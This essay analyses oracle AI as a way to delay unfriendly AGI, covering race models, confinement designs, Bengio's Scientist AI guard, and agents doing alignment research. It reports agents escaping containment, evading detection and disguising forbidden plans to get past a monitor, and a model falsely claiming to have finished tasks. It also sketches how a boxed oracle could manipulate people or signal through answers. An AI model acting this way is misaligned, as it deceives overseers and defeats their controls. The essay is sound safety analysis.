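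|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Less enmity makes the race safer. So does a higher *μ*, because a team then gains little by skimping on precautions. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high. With *μ* = 4 and enmity *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

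The more surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If every team knows all of these capabilities, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

Announcing an oracle could worsen several of these conditions. New teams might enter, and existing teams would learn more about how well their own methods work. In the table, going from two teams that know nothing to five that know their own capability raises the risk from 0% to 67%.

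The model gives a probability of disaster but no dates, so it supports the idea of acceleration only indirectly, by assuming that teams finish sooner if they take fewer precautions. It also covers only one race, which ends when the first AI is built. If that AI is an oracle, teams will rush to build an agent only if being first to do so brings another large advantage. An owner who already gets most of what they want from an oracle has less reason to rush. However, one forum commenter expected that an owner would feel forced to ask dangerous questions, because other people would soon have oracles and would ask them too.

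### False reassurance

An oracle that behaves well for years could lead people to drop precautions that would have delayed an agent. Nesov raised a similar worry about safety guidelines in the 2012 thread, but here the oracle's own record makes the problem seem solved. This would do harm only if people take the record as evidence that agents are safe, relax their precautions because of it, and are wrong.

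Even a long record of harmless answers from an oracle doesn't rule out many harmful actions by an agent that acts far more often. If an oracle has given 10,000 answers and none has done harm, a standard statistical rule says the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that took a million actions would do something harmful about 300 times.

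The rule also assumes that the actions resemble the answers, which is doubtful. An oracle that only wrote reports for people to review never had the chance to misuse a bank account. If it could tell that people were watching, it might also have behaved well only for that reason.

There is little direct evidence that people make this mistake. The public had used ChatGPT for more than three years when OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, and the chatbot's harmless replies gave little indication of what those agents would do. But commercial pressure could explain why companies built agents just as well as false confidence could.

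People could also ask the oracle whether an agent would be safe. In 2005, Bostrom found an oracle appealing partly because people could take a superintelligence's advice about what would happen, instead of launching a powerful AI and hoping for the best. If an honest oracle warned against building an agent, its good record would make the warning more persuasive. But this helps only people who ask and are willing to accept an unwelcome answer. The oracle must also be honest, since a dishonest one could build up a good record and then tell its owner that an agent would be safe.

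## How an oracle could hold unfriendly AGI back

An oracle could delay unfriendly AGI, making the window longer than the oracle's head start. It could replace an agent that somebody was about to build, meet demand that would otherwise have funded agents, or give governments a simpler rule to agree on. Its owner could also use its answers to stop other projects, and people might become frightened and slow down.

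### An oracle in place of an agent

Armstrong hoped that projects on course to build unfriendly AGI could be persuaded to build oracles instead. His undated paper *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives a reason why projects with very different values might agree to this. Any group that builds an autonomous AI it considers safe has to give it most of the group's own values, so libertarians, communists and religious believers would each build a different one. But they would all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately, even if their values differed as much as Hitler's and Gandhi's, to use Armstrong's example.

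He inferred that a safe oracle is also far easier to build. His rough measure of difficulty was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of something. An oracle's specification can leave out a full description of a group's values, which would be very long.

However, a short instruction can still be hard to make precise, as Armstrong's own example of "stay in the box" shows. Programmers would have to define the oracle (including every copy and near-copy of its code), the box, and what counts as staying in. The definition would have to let waste heat leave the box but forbid a laser that cuts through the wall. Armstrong also conceded that if the oracle works by maximising a numerical score for outcomes, finding a score that makes it harmless is not much simpler than finding one for an autonomous AI.

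Two hostile governments could agree on a specification for a safe oracle without settling who may question it. Each might then hurry to finish its own oracle first, for fear of what the other would ask.

Diversion also causes a delay only if the project would otherwise have built an agent. In the earlier invented example, diverting a project that would have finished an unfriendly AGI in 2036 put the date off to 2039, but stopping it would have put the date off to 2044. Let *q* be the chance that the project would have agreed to stop. Without the oracle, the expected date of unfriendly AGI is

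2036 + 8*q*

which is earlier than 2039 only if *q* is below 3/8, or 37.5%. In general, diversion beats persuasion on average if *q* is less than *W*/*G*, where *G* is the time between the first project and the next.

Armstrong thought *q* was small. He wrote that people were unlikely to convince the world to back off from AI research, though trying would have a tiny but real effect. Even if he was right, *G* limits what diversion can achieve, because the leading laboratories of 2026 are months apart, not eight years. If the runner-up is six months from finishing an unfriendly agent, diverting the leader gains six months at most, unless somebody diverts or stops the runner-up too.

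### Meeting the demand for agents

Fewer people would pay for agents if oracles did most of what they wanted. *Tools versus agents* grants that a tool is very effective for finding a route between towns, but its author expects an agent to be much more useful for complex plans that involve research and experiments.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that research doesn't need an agent. In its scheme, an AI without goals generates theories that fit the existing data and estimates how probable each one is. It then proposes the experiments that would best distinguish the theories. People carry out an experiment and add the results to the data, and the cycle repeats.

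The AI ranks experiments by expected information gain, the average amount by which the result would reduce uncertainty. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. An experiment that would turn out the same under both has a gain of zero, while one that would certainly succeed under one theory and fail under the other has a gain of one bit, enough to decide between them. Choosing the better experiment requires good predictions but no ability to run a laboratory.

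An oracle might satisfy a drug company, because clinical trials take years no matter who designs them, but it would not satisfy a trading firm that loses money while a person reads each answer. Gwern had customers like the trading firm in mind.

Customers who still want agents could spend enough to pay for building one. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would be worth on the order of $10 quadrillion today. The figure is very rough, but if oracles supplied 99.9% of that value, agents would still be worth $10 trillion. One unfriendly agent is enough to close the window, so a smaller market helps only if it discourages or slows the developers who would otherwise have built that agent first. Drexler, who expected specialised AI services to do most of the work, accepted that dangerous superintelligent agents could still emerge fairly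 easily.

Oracles could still slow the development of agents for a while by drawing away investors and researchers. People would also lose less by giving up agents if they had oracles. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will find it easier to agree on global rules against the worst risks if they can get many of the benefits of AI safely.

### A rule that stops at oracles

Steve Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of oracle ("tool") AI research*, thought a common objection to oracles was backwards. The objection is that agents can do more, and do it faster, so society would have to agree never to build agents. Byrnes replied that whatever kind of safe AI people build, somebody will be tempted to try a more powerful and less safe design, so society will need to agree to stop somewhere. He thought oracles were a good place to stop because they could help develop technology and improve human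 decisions. If an oracle wasn't capable enough, people could ask it how to build a better one.

Byrnes gave two reasons why stopping at oracles would be easier than stopping later. One was that turning an oracle into a free-roaming agent would probably take more work than making a safe agent dangerous, which a rogue employee could do by removing the code that made the agent ask for permission. However, he doubted that this barrier would be very high and said it would depend on the oracle's design and on who had access.

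His other reason was that the rule would be simple: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." Outside inspectors would have at least a chance of verifying compliance. If the rule instead allowed agents with small enough effects on the world, inspectors would have to decide what counts as small enough, and every developer would argue about it.

He offered all this with low confidence and assumed that people could make oracles honest. In 2022 he added a note that the post was old, had some errors and was "certainly not reflective" of his thinking by then. He didn't say what the errors were, but some weaknesses are easy to find.

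An oracle that can explain how to build a better oracle can probably also explain how to build an agent, which lowers the technical barrier to building one. If the builders trained the system to act and restricted it afterwards, the rogue employee again only has to remove a restriction. Regulators could also control how developers train their systems, but inspectors would then have to examine months of training as well as a screen.

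The rule is also easy to follow without serving its purpose, because a program like Auto-GPT can read the screen and act on the output. A useful rule would have to cover whatever is connected to the oracle, and perhaps people who follow its advice without thinking.

Byrnes wanted to ban only general agents that act on the world. He would have allowed ordinary robots and automated systems, but admitted he wasn't sure where to draw the line. A commenter replied that a company near the line would do everything it could to show that its next upgrade was still narrow AI, especially if a competitor stood to gain. The commenter quoted a 2012 paper by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who doubted that anyone could devise a rigorous test to separate the two kinds. They mentioned a workshop where a dozen AGI experts had tried and failed.

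Companies would have to give up more under the rule now than when Byrnes proposed it. In 2019 they would mostly have given up products they had not yet built, but by 2026 Anthropic's agents were writing most of its code. Companies could argue that such agents are legal because they fall short of AGI, but if regulators accept that argument, companies can keep improving the agents until somebody builds AGI.

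### Using the answers to stop other projects

The owner of the first oracle might use it to prevent anyone else from building an unfriendly AGI. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a forum post, outlines a plan in which the owner earns $100 billion or more from the oracle's answers. The owner then uses the money and the oracle's inventions to run an international organisation that watches for dangerous AGI research, persuades researchers to stop, and helps enforce international bans. The author calls this "a stupid plan" and hopes others will improve it. Enforcement is the weakest step, because an organisation that finds a secret project still needs somebody with the power to shut it down.

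Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" for an action that would change the whole situation for the better. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* explains that his definition, written up in 2015, requires a large positive difference a billion years later. He set the standard so high to exclude projects that are merely helpful.

In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty of using an oracle safely with an imagined conversation between Alice, who thinks an AI that only answers questions sounds safe, and Bob, who doubts it. Alice proposes sealing the oracle in a chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers. Bob replies that it might find a way to alter the radio signal, or might manipulate the people who receive the answers. Alice then limits each answer to a few bits and controls when it arrives, so that the timing can't carry a message. She suggests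 asking which of two policies would better protect the world from AI. Bob objects that a hostile oracle could use even that answer to steer people towards a hostile AI.

They end with a machine that works like this:

- People choose a mathematical statement in advance.
- The oracle looks for a proof of it from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the usual foundation of mathematics.
- A simple program checks the proof and reports 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't.
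- The machine destroys the proof before anybody can read it.

The oracle can't persuade anyone, because nobody sees its words. It also can't get a false proof past a correctly written checker, so people can trust a 1. But it can withhold a valid proof, so they can't conclude much from a 0.

Bob agrees that this might be safe but thinks it is useless for saving the world. Alice says it could advance mathematics by more than people would manage in two centuries. Bob answers that researchers at MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) spend most of their time working out which theorems they need, so having the machine from the start would have put their work a week or a month ahead. An oracle that suggested the theorems would help them more, but it could also slip a hidden flaw into the design of a future AI.

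Learning that a conjecture is provable doesn't stop another laboratory from building an agent and closing the window. OpenAI's 2026 results on the Navier–Stokes equations and Yang–Mills theory are the kind of progress Alice describes, and neither gave anybody a way to stop a rival. This supports Bob only weakly, since nobody chose those problems for that purpose. Somebody might still think of a theorem whose proof would help.

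To stop rivals, an owner would need answers to messier questions, such as how to find a hidden data centre or how to win a government's support for a ban. No program can check those answers line by line, so the owner would have to trust the oracle much more. Stopping rivals might also require faster or more complicated action than people could manage on an oracle's advice. Bengio and colleagues think humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one, because treaties and regulation can reduce the risk but not remove it. If they are right, an owner who set out to prevent unfriendly AGI might end up converting the oracle into an agent.

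### Scientist AI as a check on agents

An oracle could also examine the actions that agents propose and block the dangerous ones. This is one of the main purposes of "Scientist AI", a system that Bengio and colleagues proposed in February 2025. One part of the system would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer is true.

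Suppose the water utility's agent tries to lower the pressure near the hospital, and its safety rules forbid endangering patients. The Scientist AI would consider the plausible interpretations of that rule and estimate the probability that the action violates the rule under at least one of them. If the estimate were 3% and the managers had set a limit of 0.1%, it would block the action. The agent would have to find another way to save electricity or leave the decision to people.

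Such a guard must have no goals of its own, or it might let harmful actions through on purpose. Bengio and his colleagues think that today's language models can pick up goals by imitating people, who have goals, and by learning to give answers that people reward. They want to train Scientist AI instead on data that presents statements as things people wrote, rather than as facts, so the system would have to explain why people wrote them. They would also never reward it for what happens after people read its answers.

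They also argue from simplicity. The system would give theories with shorter descriptions a higher initial probability, halving it for each extra bit. If a hidden agenda took 10 extra bits to describe, a theory that included it would start out 2^10, or 1,024, times less probable.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal into a formal argument. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. In a simplified example, a harmful scheme needs 20 approvals, and training leaves a 10% chance that the predictor underestimates the danger each time. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is 1 in 10^20. But a single fault could cause all 20 errors, so the argument also depends on training not favouring predictors with such a fault. The researchers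 therefore rule out rewarding the predictor for the consequences of its answers. Given this and several other assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

The proof doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures danger by what one would expect from the available evidence, so the predictor could miss a hazard that the evidence doesn't hint at. The researchers have specified what the step separating claims from facts must achieve, but they haven't supplied a finished algorithm for it.

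Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is developing the system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, though it describes itself as a formal case resting on assumptions and not an absolute guarantee. The paper's experiments to test those assumptions are still proposals.

LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, which described LawZero's system as still under construction in November 2026. Nvidia donated computing resources to LawZero in July 2026, and in September LawZero announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and build its own computing infrastructure in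 Canada.

Older criticisms of oracles apply to Scientist AI too. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that nobody knows how to build an oracle that isn't secretly an agent, and that finding out seems as hard as any other problem in AI safety. The 2026 paper is a serious attempt at an answer, but it will be hard to judge until somebody trains and tests the system.

Even a perfect guard protects only against agents whose owners use it. A developer careless enough to build an unfriendly AGI may also refuse a guard that blocks profitable actions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by putting it in a loop like Auto-GPT's. They rely on security, law and the system's own guardrails to prevent this. They also say more research is needed on whether the guard would be reliable against a general agent that hides its goals. LawZero says it is currently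 researching how to extend its system to agents.

A good guard could lengthen the window by catching dangerous agents, or shorten it by making companies more willing to run them. If it blocked 99% of harmful actions and companies responded by running 100 times as many agents, the same number of harmful actions would get through. Bengio was not planning to build an unfriendly agent, so Scientist AI diverts work from such agents only to the extent that it attracts staff and money from companies that build agents.

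### Warning

An oracle might also delay unfriendly AGI by predicting a disaster in time for people to prevent it. Such a prediction is awkward to make because a successful warning prevents the event it predicts. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking a predictor what would happen if its answer had no influence on the world. They want to avoid self-fulfilling predictions, but the method also suits warnings, since a developer wants to know what will happen if it carries on as planned. The developer could still refuse to believe the prediction, and nobody could prove it right without going ahead with the plan.

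Armstrong was counting on something simpler, that people would take the danger seriously once they had seen an oracle. Nobody has tested this, but a different warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bengio discussed that summer's incidents in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, noting that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them.

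OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In late September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

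Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. BetaKit reported in September that several researchers from large AI developers had publicly warned that the technology could "kill all humans", potentially within a decade. In an interview for CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio went beyond asking for safeguards and called on companies, governments and the laboratories' employees to stop developing ever more capable AI.

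The US government did not try to slow anyone down. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, which no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI and had said a few days earlier that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

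The pauses are limited evidence against Armstrong's view that developers won't stop when asked. OpenAI stopped after its own agents had done harm, and it meant to start again. A company that will pause for safeguards may still refuse to give up AGI. The pauses also probably had little effect on when unfriendly AGI would arrive. A two-week pause delayed it by about two weeks at most if OpenAI was going to build the first one, and may have made no difference if a competitor was.

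Some of the alarm did benefit an alternative to agents. When LawZero announced the funding from Canada and Germany, it cited recent incidents of AI systems crossing safety boundaries as evidence of the risks. The announcement doesn't show that the incidents changed either government's decision, which may have been in preparation for months.

All of these reactions followed harm by agents. A well-confined oracle would harm no one, so it might cause much less alarm. But it would prove that human-level AI exists, which could worry governments more than a break-in at a software company, or make them hurry to get their own oracle. Agents would also have kept causing incidents without an oracle, and those incidents would have led to some caution anyway, so only the extra caution an oracle produces can count as a delay it caused.

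## What could be done during the window

During the window, an oracle exists, its owner keeps it confined, and nobody has yet built an unfriendly AGI. Dai doubted that the oracle's answers would help anyone work out what a friendly AI should value, while Armstrong hoped the oracle would let researchers experiment.

An AI's builders need to give it a description of what people value and make it act on that description. An oracle could help with some of the description. The managers of the water utility could ask it how much extra the city's residents would pay to keep the pressure up near the hospital, then check its prediction with a survey. But no survey could show whether that sum is fair to the patients. An oracle could therefore report very accurately what people think about ethics without doing much to solve Dai's problem.

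Armstrong's hope applies better to making an AI act on the description, which is closer to engineering. Experiments have rescued other sciences from bad theories. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory forced them to abandon the idea. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) uses this example to show how repeated testing corrects errors of judgement, but argues that alignment research can't rely on the same process. To settle whether an advanced AI is safe, researchers would have to put it where it could do serious harm and see what it does, and they may not get a second try if they have misjudged it.

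Researchers test a stand-in, such as a weaker model or an artificial situation, and then judge what the result implies about the system they care about. An oracle would be a better stand-in because it would be a confined system at or above human level, but its good behaviour would still show little about how an agent would behave.

### Answers that people can check

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from "crisp" to "fuzzy". Crisp tasks have a clear test of success, as a mathematical proof does, while fuzzy tasks have none, and reasonable experts may disagree about the results. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

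An oracle would be most useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A program can check the oracle's proofs, although people must still decide whether the theorem describes the AI they are building. Criticism is also fairly easy to check. If the oracle reports that a proposed training method would reward a model for hiding its mistakes, researchers can look for that fault. They learn much less from a report that the method has no faults. They can check a forecast by waiting, provided it concerns something they can measure before the window closes.

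Whether the next AI is safe enough to release is much harder to check. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that the AI isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, ten more papers that rely on it can't remove that 10%. Bowkis and colleagues worry that people will miss such shared assumptions, especially when AI produces far more research than anyone can read.

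They also expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to find than mistakes in human research. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some errors may be ones no person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. Models already give misleading reports of their own work. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible programming tasks 29% of the time.

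The argument is about agents that do research, but most of it also applies to an oracle, because a misleading conclusion does harm when someone believes it. An oracle not trained to please its readers, as Bengio intends for Scientist AI, would avoid part of the problem.

Researchers have two main ideas for the rest, and Bowkis and colleagues find gaps in both. One is to train the AI on similar questions with known answers and hope that its skill carries over. Nobody can confirm that it has without being able to judge the AI's answers to the remaining questions. The other is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate between two AIs, for example, a person might have to settle only the one point that decides the argument. Existing versions of this method have no good way to combine the easier judgements when those judgements share assumptions.

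### An oracle scored only when nobody reads the answer

An oracle that chooses its answers to influence the reader is a bigger worry than one that makes honest mistakes. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe two designs meant to remove the incentive to manipulate. They pessimistically assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants as much reward as possible, and could write at least one message that would persuade somebody to release it. They also assume that it can affect the world only through its answers.

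Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when nobody sees what it wrote. Suppose a laboratory has 32 proposed methods for training its next model not to lie, and wants to know which would work best. The procedure would go like this:

- The researchers choose an honesty test that a program can mark from 0 to 100, and ask the oracle what each method would score.
- The oracle writes down 32 predictions.
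- A random draw, with a chance of 1% in this example, decides whether to hide the answer. The authors call hiding it an "erasure".
- In the other 99% of cases, the laboratory shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do the researchers read the predictions.
- After an erasure, nobody reads them. The laboratory trains a model by each method, and a program compares the results with the predictions and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

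The oracle would get no reward for persuading a reader to release it, because the laboratory has already fixed the reward at zero whenever someone reads its message. It can get a reward only when the message is hidden, and only by being accurate.

The reward must also make the oracle's true estimate its best answer. One formula that does this is

reward = −(*F* − *o*)²

where *F* is the real score and *o* is the prediction. Suppose the oracle thinks a method is equally likely to score 60 or 80. If it predicts 70, it will be wrong by 10 either way, for a penalty of 100. If it predicts 80, it will be exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 the other half, for an average penalty of 200. Statisticians call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule.

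This safety method places several demands on the laboratory. Whenever an erasure happens, the laboratory has to run the experiments, which here means training 32 models. With a 1% chance of erasure, that averages about a third of a model per question, but an oracle that still needed 1,000 scored rounds to learn from would have to answer about 100,000 times. The researchers must also avoid putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If the first oracle predicted that they would, its answer would describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

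The predictions describe what happens if nobody reads them, and reading them can change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. They assumed that a published prediction would influence investors and customers, so a company on course to make 6 would make 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero in the rounds where predictions were hidden, but not in the rounds where they were published. The effect would probably be smaller for the honesty test, unless researchers read the predictions and changed the methods.

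A more serious loss is that the program can only score a test, not honesty itself. If one of the methods teaches the model to recognise the test, the oracle should correctly predict a high score for that method. The laboratory also couldn't safely ask for a 33rd method and score it the same way, because after an erasure it would have to run an unread training program written by a possibly hostile system.

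The laboratory might instead ask the oracle to predict the text of the best paper that human researchers will write on the problem in the next year, and would usually get a year's work at once. But after an erasure, people would have to do the work themselves, and the window might close before they finished.

### An oracle with a short list of answers

The other design limits the oracle to a set of answers, none of which is dangerous. In the simplest version, it can reply only yes or no. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this design a "low-bandwidth" oracle and apply it to choosing which of several research projects to fund, a question much like the laboratory's.

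Suppose the 32 methods are now 32 projects, and people have checked that each is safe to try. The oracle replies with a number from 1 to 32, which carries five bits of information. The laboratory funds that project and another chosen at random. After a year, a panel compares the two, and the oracle's reward depends on how much better its choice did.

This works without an automatic test, because the panel can use its own opinion to reward qualities that nobody knows how to put into a program. But the oracle is then choosing the project that will most impress the panel, which brings back the problem with human approval. The prediction can also fulfil itself, because people read it before the result is known. If everyone hears that the oracle picked project 17, the best researchers may join it. The laboratory could reduce this effect by not telling the staff or the panel which project the oracle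 chose.

The oracle must care only about its next reward. If it cared about later ones, or if several oracles were waiting for rewards at once, individually harmless answers might add up to a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer, when people trust an oracle with at most five. Two oracles could supply five bits each, but only if people can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second.

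That rule limits how much the owner can learn in a short window. If each answer takes a year to judge, a three-year window allows three answers, or 15 bits in all, slightly more information than three letters of the alphabet. The counterfactual oracle is much faster, since the laboratory can ask again as soon as it has shut the oracle down. Both designs are still slower than an ordinary oracle, which a less careful rival could ask to write out a complete new method.

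### Capable enough to help, too weak to take over

In *AI for AI safety* (March 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a "sweet spot" in AI development. Systems in it are capable enough to greatly improve how people handle the danger, but have no realistic way to take control of the world, given the precautions people have taken.

Confining an oracle is one such precaution. If the confinement holds, it could keep a system that would be too dangerous outside in the sweet spot. Carlsmith notes that an AI might also be unable to take control because it isn't enough of an agent to try. An oracle without goals might therefore stay in the sweet spot at any level of ability, until somebody turned it into an agent.

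He wants people to use such systems for more than alignment research. The systems could help secure computers against a rogue AI, forecast how dangerous the next model will be, or design ways for rival countries to verify that each is keeping an agreement. An oracle could do a good part of this work, because much of it is advice and design. Some of the work may need less ability than alignment research, so it could begin earlier.

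Carlsmith is unsure whether people will get much from the sweet spot, where AI can help a lot with safety but can't take over. There may be no such stage, or AI may improve so fast that developers pass through it in weeks. Even with a suitable system, they may fail to get its best work, because they can't tell good safety research from bad or because the system deliberately does the work badly. He also worries that AI will learn to speed up AI research well before it can do much for safety.

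If people can slow AI down only for a limited time, he sees a case for saving the pause for the sweet spot, when each month of pause would produce more safety research. He doesn't think the case is conclusive, because earlier pauses might make later ones easier by giving people practice, and because developers who race towards the danger while promising to stop at the last moment deserve some suspicion. A commenter on the essay added that each developer has its own levels of ability and safety, and that everybody's survival depends on all the developers. One careful owner with an oracle in the sweet spot doesn't keep the window open if another owner has left the sweet spot.

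The leaders of MIRI favour a much longer pause. In early 2024 they held that people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance human minds. If they are right, an oracle would be more useful for neuroscience than for alignment.

Bostrom expects part of his "safety windfall", the burst of progress once researchers can test the real system, to come from putting that system to work on its own safety. In one of his scenarios, the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. Starting from a risk of 20%, these assumed rates give:

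| Time since the system first worked | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.3 years | 13.9% |
| 1.3 years | 10.5% |
| 6.3 years | 8.1% |

About four-fifths of the improvement comes in the first 1.3 years, but about half of the original risk remains at that point.

Safety tests may not tell people whether they have the riskier or the safer kind of system. In another version of the model, a system with a true risk of 20% has a 20% chance of failing each test. It would pass five tests in a row 33% of the time, while a system with a 10% risk would do so 59% of the time, so five passes are only weak evidence that a system is the safer kind. Bostrom thinks such tests are better at exposing a terrible system than at separating a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are also useless if the people in charge won't delay a launch when a system fails.

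### Agents that did alignment research

Researchers have begun to measure how much of this work AI can do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and complying with harmful requests.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote the code. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and another program scored it on three to five tests.

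A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model behaved well 60% of the time before training and 80% after, the method scored 50%. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a zero on any one test made the overall score zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

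For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

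Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, so they were like an oracle that gets no feedback on its answers. The result may reflect the value of trial and error more than who has better ideas, which gives some support to Armstrong.

An early trial came closer to the case that matters, in which a weaker AI helps to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The unfinished version had already received some alignment training, and the trial measured only the same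 ten faults.

All of these systems were agents, so the results apply to an oracle only by analogy. An oracle could write the methods, but people would have to run them and report the scores. If somebody spent half an hour on each of 150 methods, the work would take about two weeks instead of two days, which is tolerable if the window lasts years. Confinement might have few other drawbacks. When Chen and colleagues cut off the agents' internet access, they could detect no loss in performance, but hiding the other agents' results lowered the score from 23% to 17%. They ran each variation only once, however.

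The researchers also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. A few agents disguised forbidden plans to get them past the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The main limit is that every fault already had a test. Nobody can optimise against an unnoticed fault, or one that appears only after an AI has worked alone for days. Chen and colleagues warn that tests for these slow-to-appear faults would take far longer, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability. A chip could run 240 half-hour trials in the time it takes to run one five-day trial.

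### Safety work against the deadline

Whether faster safety research is enough depends on how fast the danger approaches. Let *m* be the yearly rate at which people find a working solution, and *u* the yearly rate at which somebody produces an unfriendly AGI. If both rates are constant and independent, the chance that neither has happened by time *t* is e^(−(*m* + *u*)*t*). The chance that the solution comes first is then

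P = ∫ *m* e^(−(*m* + *u*)*t*) d*t* = *m* / (*m* + *u*)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. With invented rates of *m* = 0.2 and *u* = 0.5, the average window is two years and P is 29%.

| What the oracle changes | *m* | *u* | Chance that the solution comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 29% |
| Safety research goes three times as fast | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% |
| Safety research and the danger both go three times as fast | 0.6 | 1.5 | 29% |
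| Safety research doubles in speed, the danger triples | 0.4 | 1.5 | 21% |
| The danger halves in speed | 0.2 | 0.25 | 44% |

The odds depend only on the ratio of *m* to *u*. An oracle that speeds up everything equally doesn't change them, but it brings the average time to the outcome down from 17 months to six. To improve the odds, its owner has to use it more for safety than for capability, or use it to slow other people down. The fourth row shows the case Carlsmith fears, in which AI helps capability research more than safety research.

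In practice, the rates wouldn't be constant. If Bostrom is right about the windfall, *m* would start high and fall, while *u* would probably start low and rise as more groups obtained oracles. Both trends would make the first months of the window the best. The rates also depend on each other, since a discovery about how an AI works can make it more capable as well as safer.

The formula also leaves out the possibility that the first apparent solution is wrong. If half of the apparent solutions were wrong and people relied on them anyway, tripling the speed of safety research would give a 27% chance of a good outcome, slightly lower than the chance with the slow but reliable research in the first row. So the errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe could cancel the benefit of faster research.

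Even a correct solution takes time to spread, and an oracle may not shorten that time. Suppose a solution takes one year to find and another year for governments and rival laboratories to adopt, and the window is three years long. Adoption finishes with a year to spare. If an oracle makes all research three times as fast, the solution takes four months to find but still a year to adopt, and the window shrinks to one year, so adoption finishes four months too late.

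## How long the window might last

Armstrong's only answer to Dai's question about the window was that oracles help most in a medium-speed takeoff, because people could use them for experiments along the way. In a fast takeoff, an oracle might go from matching its builders to far surpassing them within days, before any experiment has finished. In a slow takeoff, he expected the world to have moved beyond oracles by the time AI was intelligent enough to be dangerous.

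### Takeoff speed

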